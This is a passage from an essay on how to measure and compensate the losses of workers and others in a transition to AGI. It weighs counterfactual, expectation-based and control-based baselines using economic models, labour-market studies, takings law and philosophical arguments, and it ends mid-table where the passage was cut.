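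They are fairly optimistic about AI, because much of what the winners receive is a windfall that governments can tax without discouraging anyone. They doubt that Bill Gates would have invested or innovated much less if he had been told at the start that he would lose half of his returns above $10 billion. But they mostly reason about two groups, workers and entrepreneurs. Almost every change hurts someone, so they prefer to study groups large enough to matter politically and to leave unlucky individuals, such as an entrepreneur whom a competitor outdoes, to a safety net. Even if a minister who relies on their analysis is right that workers will gain as a group, the translator could still lose.

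### Profits, wages and rents

Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish two ways innovation redistributes income. The first is the surplus innovators earn, which often exceeds what the innovation cost them. Governments can reduce this surplus with taxes, competition law or shorter patents. The second is the change in wages and prices for people who had nothing to do with the innovation, such as a radiologist whose pay falls because software can read scans.

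The wage effect is easiest to see if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Suppose 100 workers and 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, of which each side gets half. (Output is the square root of capital times labour.) Machines that do the work of 21 more people raise output to 110. But labour is now less scarce, so the 100 human workers' pay falls from 50 to 45.5. The owners of the original capital see their income rise from 50 to 55, and the owners of the machines get the remaining 9.5. For a very small addition of machine labour, Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the two changes cancel out exactly:

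existing labour × change in the wage + capital × change in its return = 0

The owners of the original capital did nothing to earn their extra 5. A tax of about 4.5 on that windfall would restore the workers to 50 and leave the owners slightly ahead. But if ordinary investment would have raised the workers' pay to 55 over the same period, they are 9.5 below what they would have earned without AGI, and the tax would cover less than half of that loss.

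In the longer run, investors build more of whatever is scarce, and wages may recover unless production also depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land. Landowners then absorb the gains, and workers' real wages fall. Even if nominal wages don't fall, richer people may outbid workers for houses near city centres. A land tax could pay for compensation in this case, since nobody can respond by producing less land.

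All of these remedies require a government with power over both the winners and the losers. If a call-centre worker in Manila loses her job to a system whose owners live in California, the Philippine government can't easily tax the owners, and American voters may not care to compensate her. Korinek and Stiglitz raise this problem for trade. When a country lowers its trade barriers, world prices change and redistribute income among all other countries, and only transfers between countries can undo this. They suggest that technological progress may be the easier case, but it might not be for a country that earns much of its income from selling office work abroad, because AI would lower the price of that work.

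### Wages with and without AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a path without AGI and several with it. It divides work into small tasks of varying complexity, and machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. Automation raises productivity and encourages investment, both of which push wages up, but it also leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if some tasks are never automated.

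In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, people always have some harder task left to do, and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century in advanced countries. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task, after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other. Output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a fourth scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then rise again once investment has caught up.

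Even without AGI, machines would take over some tasks every year. If ordinary software would have replaced a bookkeeper's job by 2035, she therefore can't count her salary after 2035 as a loss from AGI.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that total wages in an AGI economy are never lower than before AGI, which sounds like the opposite. Restrepo argues that some workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before. If a small, representative part of the workforce did this, they would produce the equivalent of their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose the equivalent of their new ones. The move can't increase total output, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The new wages must therefore be at least as high as the old.

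Restrepo's proof is elegant, but it compares wages at every later date with wages at the start, a baseline closer to today's income than to the no-AGI path. If total wages rose by 20 percent over 15 years but would have risen by 35 percent without AGI, workers as a group would gain by his comparison but end up 11 percent below the no-AGI path. He also considers a version in which AI does scientific work, so technology keeps improving and wages rise with it. Wages might then exceed those on the no-AGI path, especially because he assumes that without AGI in science, population growth limits technological progress.

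The proof also concerns only total wages, so some workers could still lose. When machines learn the last task that a group of workers could do, those workers' pay drops to the cost of the computing power that would replace them. The proof fails if people need other scarce inputs, such as land and energy, because a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. But that sum could rise while wages fall, so workers who own no land could be worse off.

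Capital explains much of the difference between the two papers. In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines can do everything, a worker earns exactly what she would earn in an economy with the same general level of productivity but no capital. That wage is no lower than at Restrepo's starting point, which has no machines, but it is far lower than today's wage, because most people now have plenty of capital to work with.

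| Model | Result for wages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Fall at first, and may recover unless land or another fixed input is scarce | The economy just before the innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | Collapse when machines can do every task | A path on which wages keep rising |
| Restrepo | The total is never lower than at the start | A pre-AGI economy that does not grow |

### Measuring a loss against a path nobody took

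To estimate what someone would have earned if an event had not happened to them, economists look for similar people who did not experience it. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, did this for workers who left distressed firms after many years there. According to *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, they used Pennsylvania administrative records for 1974 to 1986 and kept only workers who had been in the same job for six years at the beginning of 1980. Their control group was the workers who then stayed continuously employed until 1986. The displaced workers' long-term losses averaged 25 percent a year. Their earnings began to fall behind before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms had substantial losses.

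Suppose a steelworker earned $40,000 before a layoff and earns $33,000 six years later, while pay for similar workers who kept their jobs rose from $40,000 to $44,000. His loss is $7,000 compared with his old pay and $11,000, or 25 percent, compared with their current pay. The gap between these two measures would be larger for someone at the start of a career, when pay normally rises fast.

Comparing displaced workers with a control group who stayed employed for six years in a row can exaggerate the loss, because staying employed that long takes some luck. A worker whose firm survived in 1981 might have lost his job in 1984 anyway. Estimated losses also vary by place. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* finds that workers in Connecticut lost more than 30 percent of their earnings immediately after a mass layoff, but no more than 15 percent six years later. It concludes that losses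 were larger in Pennsylvania because an unusually high proportion of displaced workers there were claiming unemployment insurance, and the losses were concentrated among claimants.

A transition that affects every industry would leave nobody untouched to serve as a control group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) already face this difficulty in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. The paper, whose August update runs to June 2026, finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with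 15 percent below in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent figure compares exposed young workers with less exposed ones, who also live in a world with AI. If employment in both groups would have grown by 5 percent without AI, the exposed occupations are 15 percent below the no-AGI path and the others are 5 percent above it. If young people's employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by 11 percent anyway, AI has not reduced their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated what AI caused. In their regressions, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it halves when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap is also smaller in national survey data, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

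One rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that working from home makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, and that the jobs people can do at home are largely the ones exposed to AI. They analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

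Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same approach on their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the two teams disagree because their data differ. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, finds lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work and no consistent harm from AI, according to *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). The timing also counts against AI as the whole explanation, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the newsletter Forked Lightning, in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, argues that remote work turned junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. On that view, AI and remote work may have harmed junior workers only in combination.

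If a graduate can't find a first job as a financial analyst, her claim to compensation depends on which explanation is right. If firms would have stopped hiring beginners because of remote work alone, she has not lost from AI by this baseline. If AI is responsible, she has lost a career she would otherwise have started, but her name won't appear in payroll records because firms reduced hiring rather than laying people off.

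### Which world without AGI?

"Without AGI" could mean that nobody ever builds it, somebody builds it later, or a rival builds it instead. A critic of how companies share the gains may be making a fourth comparison, with a world where the same people build AGI at the same time under different rules. Suppose the translator has ten working years left. She would earn $70,000 a year without AGI and $60,000 a year after the transition, so if the transition comes now, she will earn $600,000 in total.

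| What would have happened instead | Her earnings over ten years | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AGI | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| Developers build it six years later | $660,000 | $60,000 |
| A rival builds it six months later | $605,000 | $5,000 |
| Developers build it now, and everyone gets a grant of $40,000 a year | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

Her life is the same in every row, but her loss ranges from $5,000 to $400,000. Which row is right depends on the complaint. If she objects to the transition as a whole, the first row is the natural choice. A government deciding whether to impose a delay needs the second, though it would also have to count the deaths that AGI might have prevented during the delay. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could benefit workers significantly but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

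The last row is a different kind of comparison. Almost anyone would have received more under some other rule, so if every such rule counted as a baseline, almost everyone would be a loser. The translator first has to show that she was entitled to the grant, and she can't show that by pointing to the no-AGI path.

### The rival who would have built it anyway

If the translator sues an AI company, the company will prefer the third row. It can argue that its rival was six months behind, so its own decision cost her $5,000 instead of $100,000. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces a result that a backup would otherwise have produced. The rival could have used the same defence if it had won the race. Under this defence, neither company is responsible for the other $95,000 of her loss, although she would still have that money if both had stayed out of the race.

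The usual reply is to judge the developers together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limits the people responsible for such a set to the smallest group who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently.

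This fits an AI race fairly well, because the rivals are actually building the technology. But it can pick out an odd group. If every developer needs one manufacturer's chips, the smallest group that could have prevented the transition might be that manufacturer alone. The reply is also weaker against a rival that had only planned to build the technology, because that rival did not help cause the transition.

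These difficulties matter less for compensation than for blame. A government can measure the translator's loss against a world in which no developer builds AGI, then divide the bill by some other rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not prove which manufacturer had made the pills that injured them, so the Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. AI companies could similarly pay in proportion to their revenue. A foreign rival might refuse to pay, but the translator's loss would be just as large.

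### People who would not have existed

A no-AGI baseline gives no level of welfare for someone who would never have been born without AGI. Suppose a couple meet in 2035 because both lost their jobs in the transition and moved to the same town. Without the transition, their daughter would not exist, so she can't be worse off than she would have been. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It would soon affect many people, because even a small change in when a couple conceive produces a different child. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

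If this is right, a transition that left everyone in 2150 poor would have no losers in 2150, as long as their lives were worth living. The total compensation owed would shrink as people born before the transition died, and after a century or so there would be nobody left to compensate. Many people find this hard to accept. One response is to compare whole generations, asking whether the people of 2150 are worse off than the different people who would have lived in their place. This can show that the transition made the world worse, but it does not identify anyone whom a payment would restore to the life they would have had without the transition. Another response is that everyone has a claim to a decent life, regardless of what would have happened without the transition, but this gives up the counterfactual baseline for these people.

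The problem also affects claims about gains. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss a long-run version of "trickle-down" economics in which innovators eventually become so rich that ordinary workers benefit too, even if an entire generation suffers first. They suggest the industrial revolution may be an example. But a hand-loom weaver who died poor in 1840 did not gain from his great-grandson's wages. For the industrial revolution to be a Pareto improvement, somebody would have had to compensate him while he was alive.

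### Making workers prove the cause

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, and for sixty years the program helped workers only if they had lost their jobs because of imports. It offered retraining and extended income support, and later it also paid some older workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. To qualify, a group of workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators checked whether imports were responsible.

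The original test required imports to be the major factor in the layoffs, and tariff cuts to be the main reason for the imports. It was so strict that the government approved no workers until 1969. In 1974 Congress relaxed the test to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The new test is easier to meet than a counterfactual one, since imports can contribute importantly to the closure of a factory that would have closed anyway.

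The evidence on whether the programme worked is mixed. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants were earning less than similar unemployed workers four years later, though many had spent much of that time in training. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others. It estimated that approval raised workers' total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This method works only because different officials gave similar workers different answers, which suggests that they could not reliably identify the cause of job losses, as the programme required.

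The programme's authorisation lapsed on July 1, 2022. The Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers, but those already certified could keep receiving benefits. Congress had not reauthorised the programme by mid-2025.

A similar scheme for AI would have to separate, firm by firm, the effects of AI from those of remote work, interest rates and ordinary software. Economists with millions of payroll records can't yet agree even on AI's total effect. The scheme would also miss many of the young people in those records. Trade Adjustment Assistance was for workers who had lost a job or were about to, and a graduate whom no firm has hired has no layoff to cite.

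## What people expected as the baseline

A graduate whom no firm has hired chose her degree, and probably borrowed to pay for it, because she expected it to lead to a job. If expectations are the baseline, she has lost something even though she has never had a salary, but so has anyone whose expectations were too optimistic.

The word "expectation" can mean three things. A forecast is what someone thinks will happen. A hope is what she would like to happen, however unlikely. A legitimate expectation is one she was entitled to rely on, usually because someone who could fulfil it gave her reason to. Take a paralegal who thinks she will earn $90,000 in five years and hopes to become a partner on $400,000. Her firm has promised her, in writing, a post at $80,000 if she passes a law exam, and she gives up two years of evenings to pass it. AI then takes over most of her department's work and she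 ends up on $60,000. She is $30,000 below her forecast, $340,000 below her hope and $20,000 below the firm's promise. The $20,000 is the only shortfall she can ask anyone to make up.

Compensation based on mere forecasts would pay people for their own mistakes. The translator in the five-person case expected 90 but would have earned 70 without AGI, so 20 of her shortfall of 30 would have happened anyway. A more pessimistic colleague who expected 60 and earned 60 would receive nothing. It is hard to blame either of them for a bad forecast when economists who model AGI disagree about whether wages will collapse.

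A forecast can also be an average of very different outcomes. The founder who expected 1,000 may have had a 10 percent chance of 10,000 and a 90 percent chance of nothing. With an income of 400, she is 600 short of the average but better off than she would have been nine times out of ten.

### Why a disappointment feels like a loss

A disappointment can hurt even when nobody owed the person anything. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, explain this by dividing a person's satisfaction with an outcome into two parts:

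u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

Here c is what she gets and r is what she recently expected to get. The first part, m, is what c is worth to her in itself. The second part, n, is the pleasure of getting more than she expected or the pain of getting less, and the pain is greater than the pleasure when the difference is the same size. In one of their examples, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels this as a loss, even if she is richer than before.

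Suppose a person's satisfaction equals her income in thousands of dollars, plus any amount above what she expected, or minus twice any shortfall. Three colleagues each earn $50,000. The one who expected exactly that has a satisfaction of 50, the one who expected $40,000 has 60, and the one who expected $60,000 has 30. A raise of about $6,700 would bring the disappointed colleague up to 50. This is less than her $10,000 shortfall because each extra dollar both adds to her income and reduces her disappointment.

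Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people compare an outcome with what they expected, while the older view is that people compare it with what they already have. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that in nearly all the experiments behind the older view, people probably expected to keep what they had, so the results fit both theories. But someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go, and only the expectations theory explains the difference, since neither of them lost anything she owned.

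Under the model, the feeling of loss is a poor guide to how much anyone should pay, because expectations adjust after a delay. A woman who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get a long-awaited $100 still feels the loss, but presumably not forever. A translator might be miserable in the year her work disappears and be used to it five years later, even though her income is still just as low. Her disappointment alone would justify a few years of payments or plenty of advance notice, but she goes without the lost income for the rest of her career.

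### What people think an employer may do

Many people also believe that they have a right to the terms they are used to. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed people by telephone in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). Respondents heard a short story about a business and rated its action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Between 94 and 195 people answered each question below.

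| What the business did | Percent who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A photocopying shop with satisfactory business cuts its only employee's pay from $9 an hour to $7, because a local factory has closed and other shops now hire at $7 | 83 |
| The same employee leaves, and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27 |
| A house painter switches to landscaping, where the going wage is lower, and cuts his assistants' pay from $9 to $7 | 37 |
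| A company that is making money cuts pay by 5 percent, because it could easily find cheaper workers | 77 |
| A company that is losing money makes the same cut | 32 |
| During a recession without inflation, a company with a small profit cuts pay by 7 percent | 62 |
| The same company, with inflation at 12 percent, raises pay by only 5 percent | 22 |
| A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82 |

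Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people see workers and customers as entitled to the terms they have had, and firms as entitled to their usual profit. People therefore think a firm may cut pay to protect its profit but not to increase it. They also think a firm doesn't have to share its gains. When a factory's cost of making a table fell by $20, 53 percent of respondents found it acceptable to leave the price unchanged.

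These answers suggest whom the public would side with in the transition, if people still think as Canadians did in the 1980s. A profitable agency that cuts its translators' pay because machines are cheaper resembles the photocopying shop. If it moves them to checking machine translations at a lower rate, it resembles the painter, whom 63 percent of respondents excused. The graduate who never got a job has an even weaker claim than the photocopying shop's replacement, who was at least hired at $7. An employer who knew these results could avoid most of the blame by changing job descriptions and waiting for people to leave.

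Kahneman and colleagues describe what people think is fair, without claiming that they are right. They stress that existing terms become the standard because they are normal, "not necessarily because" they are just. Terms that seem unfair at first can become normal in time. If agencies paid translators half as much for ten years, people might come to defend the lower rate.

### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

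Jeremy Bentham thought that a society should protect expectations because people won't work hard or invest unless they can count on enjoying much of what they produce. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, developed this into a test of when a government should compensate people for the losses its measures cause. The test compares two costs:

- The settlement cost is the time, effort and resources it takes to reach agreement on payments, including payments to everyone else whose claim looks the same.
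- The demoralization cost is the distress of losers and their sympathisers at getting nothing, plus the production that society loses when they, and onlookers who fear being next, become discouraged or rebellious.

The government should compensate if the demoralization cost is higher than the settlement cost. If both are higher than the measure's net benefit, it should drop the measure. Suppose letting AI systems prescribe drugs would bring a net benefit of $100 million, refusing to compensate doctors would cost $40 million in demoralization, and settling their claims would cost $15 million in hearings and lawyers. The government should compensate the doctors, because the net gain would then be $85 million instead of $60 million. If the hearings and lawyers cost $50 million, it should not. The compensation itself doesn't count as a cost, because it moves money from taxpayers to doctors without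 using it up.

By this test, a grant to everyone has an advantage over a scheme like Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose officials had to investigate the cause of each layoff. But if machines do nearly all the work, society loses little output when people are too discouraged to work. This part of Bentham's case for protecting expectations is therefore weakest when the most people are disappointed, though the distress and the risk of unrest would remain. The concern about lost output is much stronger during the transition, while hospitals still need people to begin a decade of medical training.

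Michelman also limits his argument to losses from deliberate public decisions. He supposes that people can live with random misfortune, which they can insure against, but remain anxious if a majority might single them out. The translator's case falls somewhere in between, because the companies that replaced her acted on purpose but no majority voted to take away her living. Her claim against the government would be stronger if it had subsidised those companies or repealed a rule requiring courts to use human translators.

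### Kaplow's objection

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow challenged the idea that governments should usually soften the effects of a change in the law. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other uncertainty, and that markets generally handle it better than government relief does. In *Transition Policy* (2003), he restated the argument and admitted to some "excessive exuberance or carelessness" in the original, but complained that people had ignored its qualifications.

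His main analogy is to a flood plain, where people build too many houses if the government compensates everyone whose house floods. Going to medical school is also an investment, and its return depends on future rules about insurance, immigration, malpractice and much else. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and adds $100,000 to a student's earnings if the profession survives and nothing if it doesn't. If the profession has a 50 percent chance of surviving, the course adds $50,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so she would do better to skip it. If the government promises to replace any lost earnings, she is sure of the $100,000 and enrols. Even a promise to refund the $60,000 if the profession doesn't survive would tempt her, since she would lose nothing in that case and gain $40,000 otherwise.

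Insurance wouldn't distort her decision in the same way. A fair premium for replacing the $100,000 would be $50,000, and at that price she would again skip the course. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarises Kaplow's two central points as that people need an incentive to anticipate desirable changes, and that insurance markets work better than compensation unless there are market failures. That exception matters a lot for AGI, because no such insurance exists. *Uncompensated Takings* defends compensation when a government takes property, and its economic analysis calls the likely efficiency gains from switching to private insurance "negligible at best".

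Another objection is that paying a translator who trained in 2015 cannot change her decision to train. Kaplow's answer is that people learn from what governments do. If a government always rescues flooded homeowners after promising not to, builders will stop believing it. This answer is convincing for floods, which recur, but less so for a transition that happens once and leaves few professions to overinvest in. Compensation could still distort only the choices of people enrolling now, and a government could exclude them by setting a cut-off date.

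Anyone using this baseline also has to deal with Kaplow's point that unexpected gains deserve the same analysis as unexpected losses. If the translator should receive money because she got less than she expected, the shareholder, who expected 700 and got 5,000, has a windfall of 4,300 that the government could tax for the same reason. Kaplow also objects that arguments from expectations are circular. Whether people can expect compensation depends on whether governments normally provide it, so their expectations cannot settle which policy a government should have.

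Adjusting to a new rule is also a burden in itself. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues that rules should be more stable than they would otherwise be, because the benefit of a new rule is only its improvement on what people already achieved by complying with the old one. A licensing rule that made every radiologist retrain on AI tools might take a year from a 60-year-old's remaining career and do little for patients she already treats safely.

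### Investments and jobs in American law

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Courts have had to decide when a regulation does so much damage that it amounts to taking the property. Michelman suggested that they were really asking whether the owner had lost a "distinctly perceived, sharply crystallized, investment-backed expectation". The Supreme Court adopted similar language in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. They lost, partly because they could go on using the station as they had for 65 years.

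In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on when it submitted its data. The company had given the government confidential data about its pesticides, and the government later used some of it to evaluate other companies' products. Data submitted between 1972 and 1978 came with a legal guarantee of protection, so the Court held that Monsanto could reasonably expect the government to honor it. The Court found no such expectation for data submitted before the guarantee existed or after Congress changed the law.

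Someone who loses her career to AI has usually invested as heavily in it as the owner of a small building has in the building, but takings law gives her no claim. Most private employees in the United States are employed at will, so a firm can dismiss them without a reason or a warning. In a 1989 article, Jack Beermann and Joseph Singer argued that the law should recognise jobs as property. According to *Jobs as Property*, by the blogger merjet46 (2017), they thought the at-will rule "ignores the employees' property interests entirely". Whether a dismissal takes something from the worker, or a rule against unfair dismissal takes something from the firm, depends on whether the job belongs partly to the worker or only to the firm.

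American courts have recognised property in some public jobs. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided the cases of two college teachers whose contracts had not been renewed. David Roth had been hired for one year, and the Court held that he had no property interest in a second because he had no more than a "unilateral expectation" of one. Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years, and his college's handbook told teachers to feel that they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court said he should have the chance to show that this gave him a legitimate claim to his job. Success would entitle him only to a hearing, which would do little for a teacher whose college had replaced the whole department with software.

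Treating all jobs as property would help people who have one and do little for a graduate who doesn't. It might hurt her, since a firm that has to buy out its workers may hire fewer of them. It would also raise the cost of compensation, because people ask more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it.

### What makes an expectation legitimate

The simplest test of whether an expectation is legitimate is whether the law allowed it, but slaveholders could pass that test. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The slaveholders had obeyed the law, invested heavily and expected to keep what they had bought. If that makes an expectation legitimate, they had a better claim to compensation than almost anyone in the transition to superintelligence will have.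 We can avoid this result by counting only expectations that are consistent with justice, but then we need to know what justice requires before we can say whether anyone has lost.

The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha have looked for a middle position in the case of climate change. People in rich countries bought houses far from work and took jobs far from their parents, assuming they could keep burning fuel. Abandoning those plans would harm them, even if their share of the world's emissions was never fair. One view in this debate is that the legitimacy of such expectations depends on whether a legitimate political authority had permitted the conduct. A student who entered a licensed profession could make a similar claim, and would have a better moral case than a slaveholder.

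Alexander Brown instead argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* (2017) that an expectation is legitimate when a government agency was responsible for creating it, whether or not the agency is just or has legitimate authority. UEA Politics' *Legitimate expectations* illustrates his theory with a school that believes it will get government money for a new teaching block. The school knocks down an old building to make room, and a month later a new minister cancels the funding. In much of Europe, public bodies can be liable for damages if they lead people to expect something and then disappoint them (Brown 2011, *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*).

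This approach partly avoids Kaplow's circularity. Whether the ministry encouraged the school to demolish its building is a fact about the past that doesn't depend on what compensation people expect. The approach also treats the two teachers of 1972 differently for a good reason, since Sindermann's college had encouraged him to feel secure.

The transition is harder to judge than the school example because one party may create an expectation and another disappoint it. Suppose an employment agency persuaded redundant miners in 2018 to retrain as programmers, and AI then eliminated the programming jobs. The agency raised the miners' hopes, but a different company built the AI and had promised them nothing. Arguably, the agency should at least repay the cost of the retraining. But requiring it to guarantee them a programmer's salary for life would mostly discourage agencies from giving advice.

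### A student in 2015 and a student in 2026

Few people warned students who began training as accountants in 2015 that machines might soon do their work. By the time students begin the same training in 2026, such warnings are common. In May 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

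Michelman discusses two landowners in similar positions. One opens a brickyard far from any town. The town grows until it surrounds him, and the council bans brickmaking, which reduces the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Michelman thinks it "fantastic" to say that he should have foreseen this. The other landowner buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is already debating a ban on building there. If the ban comes, Michelman thinks his claim to compensation is weak, because the price should already have been lower to reflect the risk, so he got what he paid for, like someone who buys a losing sweepstakes ticket.

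The accountant of 2015 is in the same position as the brickmaker, though not indefinitely. Michelman concedes that at some point the brickmaker might have noticed the town growing toward him and should have stopped investing. He would still have a claim for the value his land had kept until then. The accountant could likewise claim for the training she had finished before the warnings became serious, but not for an expensive second qualification she started in 2026.

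The accountant of 2026 resembles the buyer of the scenic land, but her case is stronger. Land gets cheaper when buyers fear a ban, but a university doesn't halve its fees when a degree has only half a chance of being useful, and the course still takes four years. The warning is also of little use to her unless she has a safer alternative. If law, programming and translation look just as risky, choosing another career would help her no more than moving to another town that is about to ban bricks would help the brickmaker.

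Warnings can also be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Nearly ten years later, hospitals were still short of them. A student who trained as a radiologist anyway made the right choice, and it would be harsh to hold Hinton's warning against her if machines replace radiologists in 2030.

### A pensioner and a speculator

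A retired teacher has a contract for a pension of $30,000 a year, but the transition shrinks the tax revenue that pays for it, and she gets $20,000. She accepted lower pay for 35 years in return for that promise and is too old to make other plans, so her claim to the missing $10,000 is about as strong as a claim based on expectation can be. A speculator bought shares in a translation company at $10 when they had an even chance of being worth $20 or nothing, and they are now worth nothing. Repaying him would turn a fair bet into one he could not lose. The same reasoning rules out compensation for most of the founder's 600, if she lost it on a bet whose risks she understood.

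Many pensioners, however, have no promised pension, only savings in a fund. If a pensioner's fund held shares in the same translation company, she took the same kind of risk as the speculator, and her yearly statements included a warning that the value could fall. But she may be losing her only income, while he loses money he could spare. Michelman thinks the size of a loss is relevant, and distinguishes everyday losses from "once in a lifetime mayhem". This strengthens her claim to compensation, though it has more to do with how badly off she is than with what she expected.

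### Promises of abundance

Suppose an AI company announces that everyone will soon have an income of $100,000 a year, and the farmer, who earns $2,000, believes it. His income then rises to only $20,000. If the baseline is the income he expected, he has lost $80,000 a year, even though he earns ten times what he used to. He would have lost nothing if the company hadn't made the announcement.

A moderate gain can disappoint people who thought they might get rich. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 compares it with both. If losses count twice as much as gains, her disappointment at missing the $100 outweighs her relief at avoiding the $0, and she is less satisfied than if she had been sure of getting $50. Kőszegi and Rabin say they know of no evidence on whether disappointment or relief is actually stronger in such cases.

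The best reply is to compensate people for what they lost by reasonably relying on a promise, and to charge whoever made it. American courts often do this when the promise is not a binding contract. If a woman turned down a job at $30,000 a year because the company had pledged her town a basic income, she has lost that salary for as long as she can't get such a job back, but not the $100,000 she hoped for. The farmer changed nothing, so he has no claim of this kind. The company's wording also matters, since it is much more reasonable to give up a job for a signed and funded commitment than for an executive's remark in an interview.

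If a warning cancels the claims of everyone who trains for a job after it, an AI company could also reduce the compensation it would later owe by predicting mass unemployment every year. Amodei may well have been sincere, but the rule would equally reward a cynic who said the same thing. Michelman describes an official who wanted cheap land for a highway and spent ten years reminding potential builders of his plans, without offering to buy any of the land. He uses the case to show that the argument from warnings needs careful handling. A warning should count for less if it comes from the party that would otherwise have to pay.

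### People who expected little

If expectations are the baseline, the farmer, who expected 3, has no complaint about an income of 4, but the shareholder, who expected 700, can complain about 699. People learn what to expect partly from how others have treated them. A girl who grows up where girls don't go to school may never expect to go, and so can't be disappointed when she doesn't. The economist Amartya Sen has long made a similar objection to measuring welfare by how satisfied people are. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, lowering someone's expectations makes her happier with the same outcome, so a government could report fewer losers by persuading people to expect less.

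Defenders of this baseline can reply that expectations should only add to what a person can claim. The miner's expectation of 38 wouldn't cancel whatever claim he has to the 40 he earns today. This reply helps people who can claim a lot under another baseline, but the other baselines don't give the farmer much either, since he has only 2 today and would have had 5 without AGI.

A more ambitious reply sets the baseline at what people were entitled to expect, whatever they did expect. The girl was entitled to expect an education, so she has lost one even if she never thought of getting one. This seems right, but the baseline now depends on a view of what everyone can claim from the start, rather than on her own expectations. The farmer would need such a view to explain why 20 out of 5,515 is too little.

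## Claims to a share of control as the baseline

The farmer may also mind who runs his valley. Suppose he and his neighbours used to meet every spring to decide when to open the sluices, and anyone could object. After the transition, a company's machines manage the river, and the company pays every household ten times what it used to earn. His crops never go short of water, but if the company ever decides to flood the valley, he can't stop it. He has gained by the first three baselines, because he has more than he had before, would have had without AGI, or expected to have. But he no longer has a say over the river, and that counts as a loss if he had a claim to one.

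### Four kinds of control

People can have one kind of control without another. A prisoner in Norway can vote but can't decide when to have dinner. An Indian engineer in Dubai runs his own life but has no vote there. The table shows four kinds of control and how someone could lose each while getting richer.

| Kind of control | Can everyone have more of it at once? | How a richer person could lose it |
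|---|---|---|
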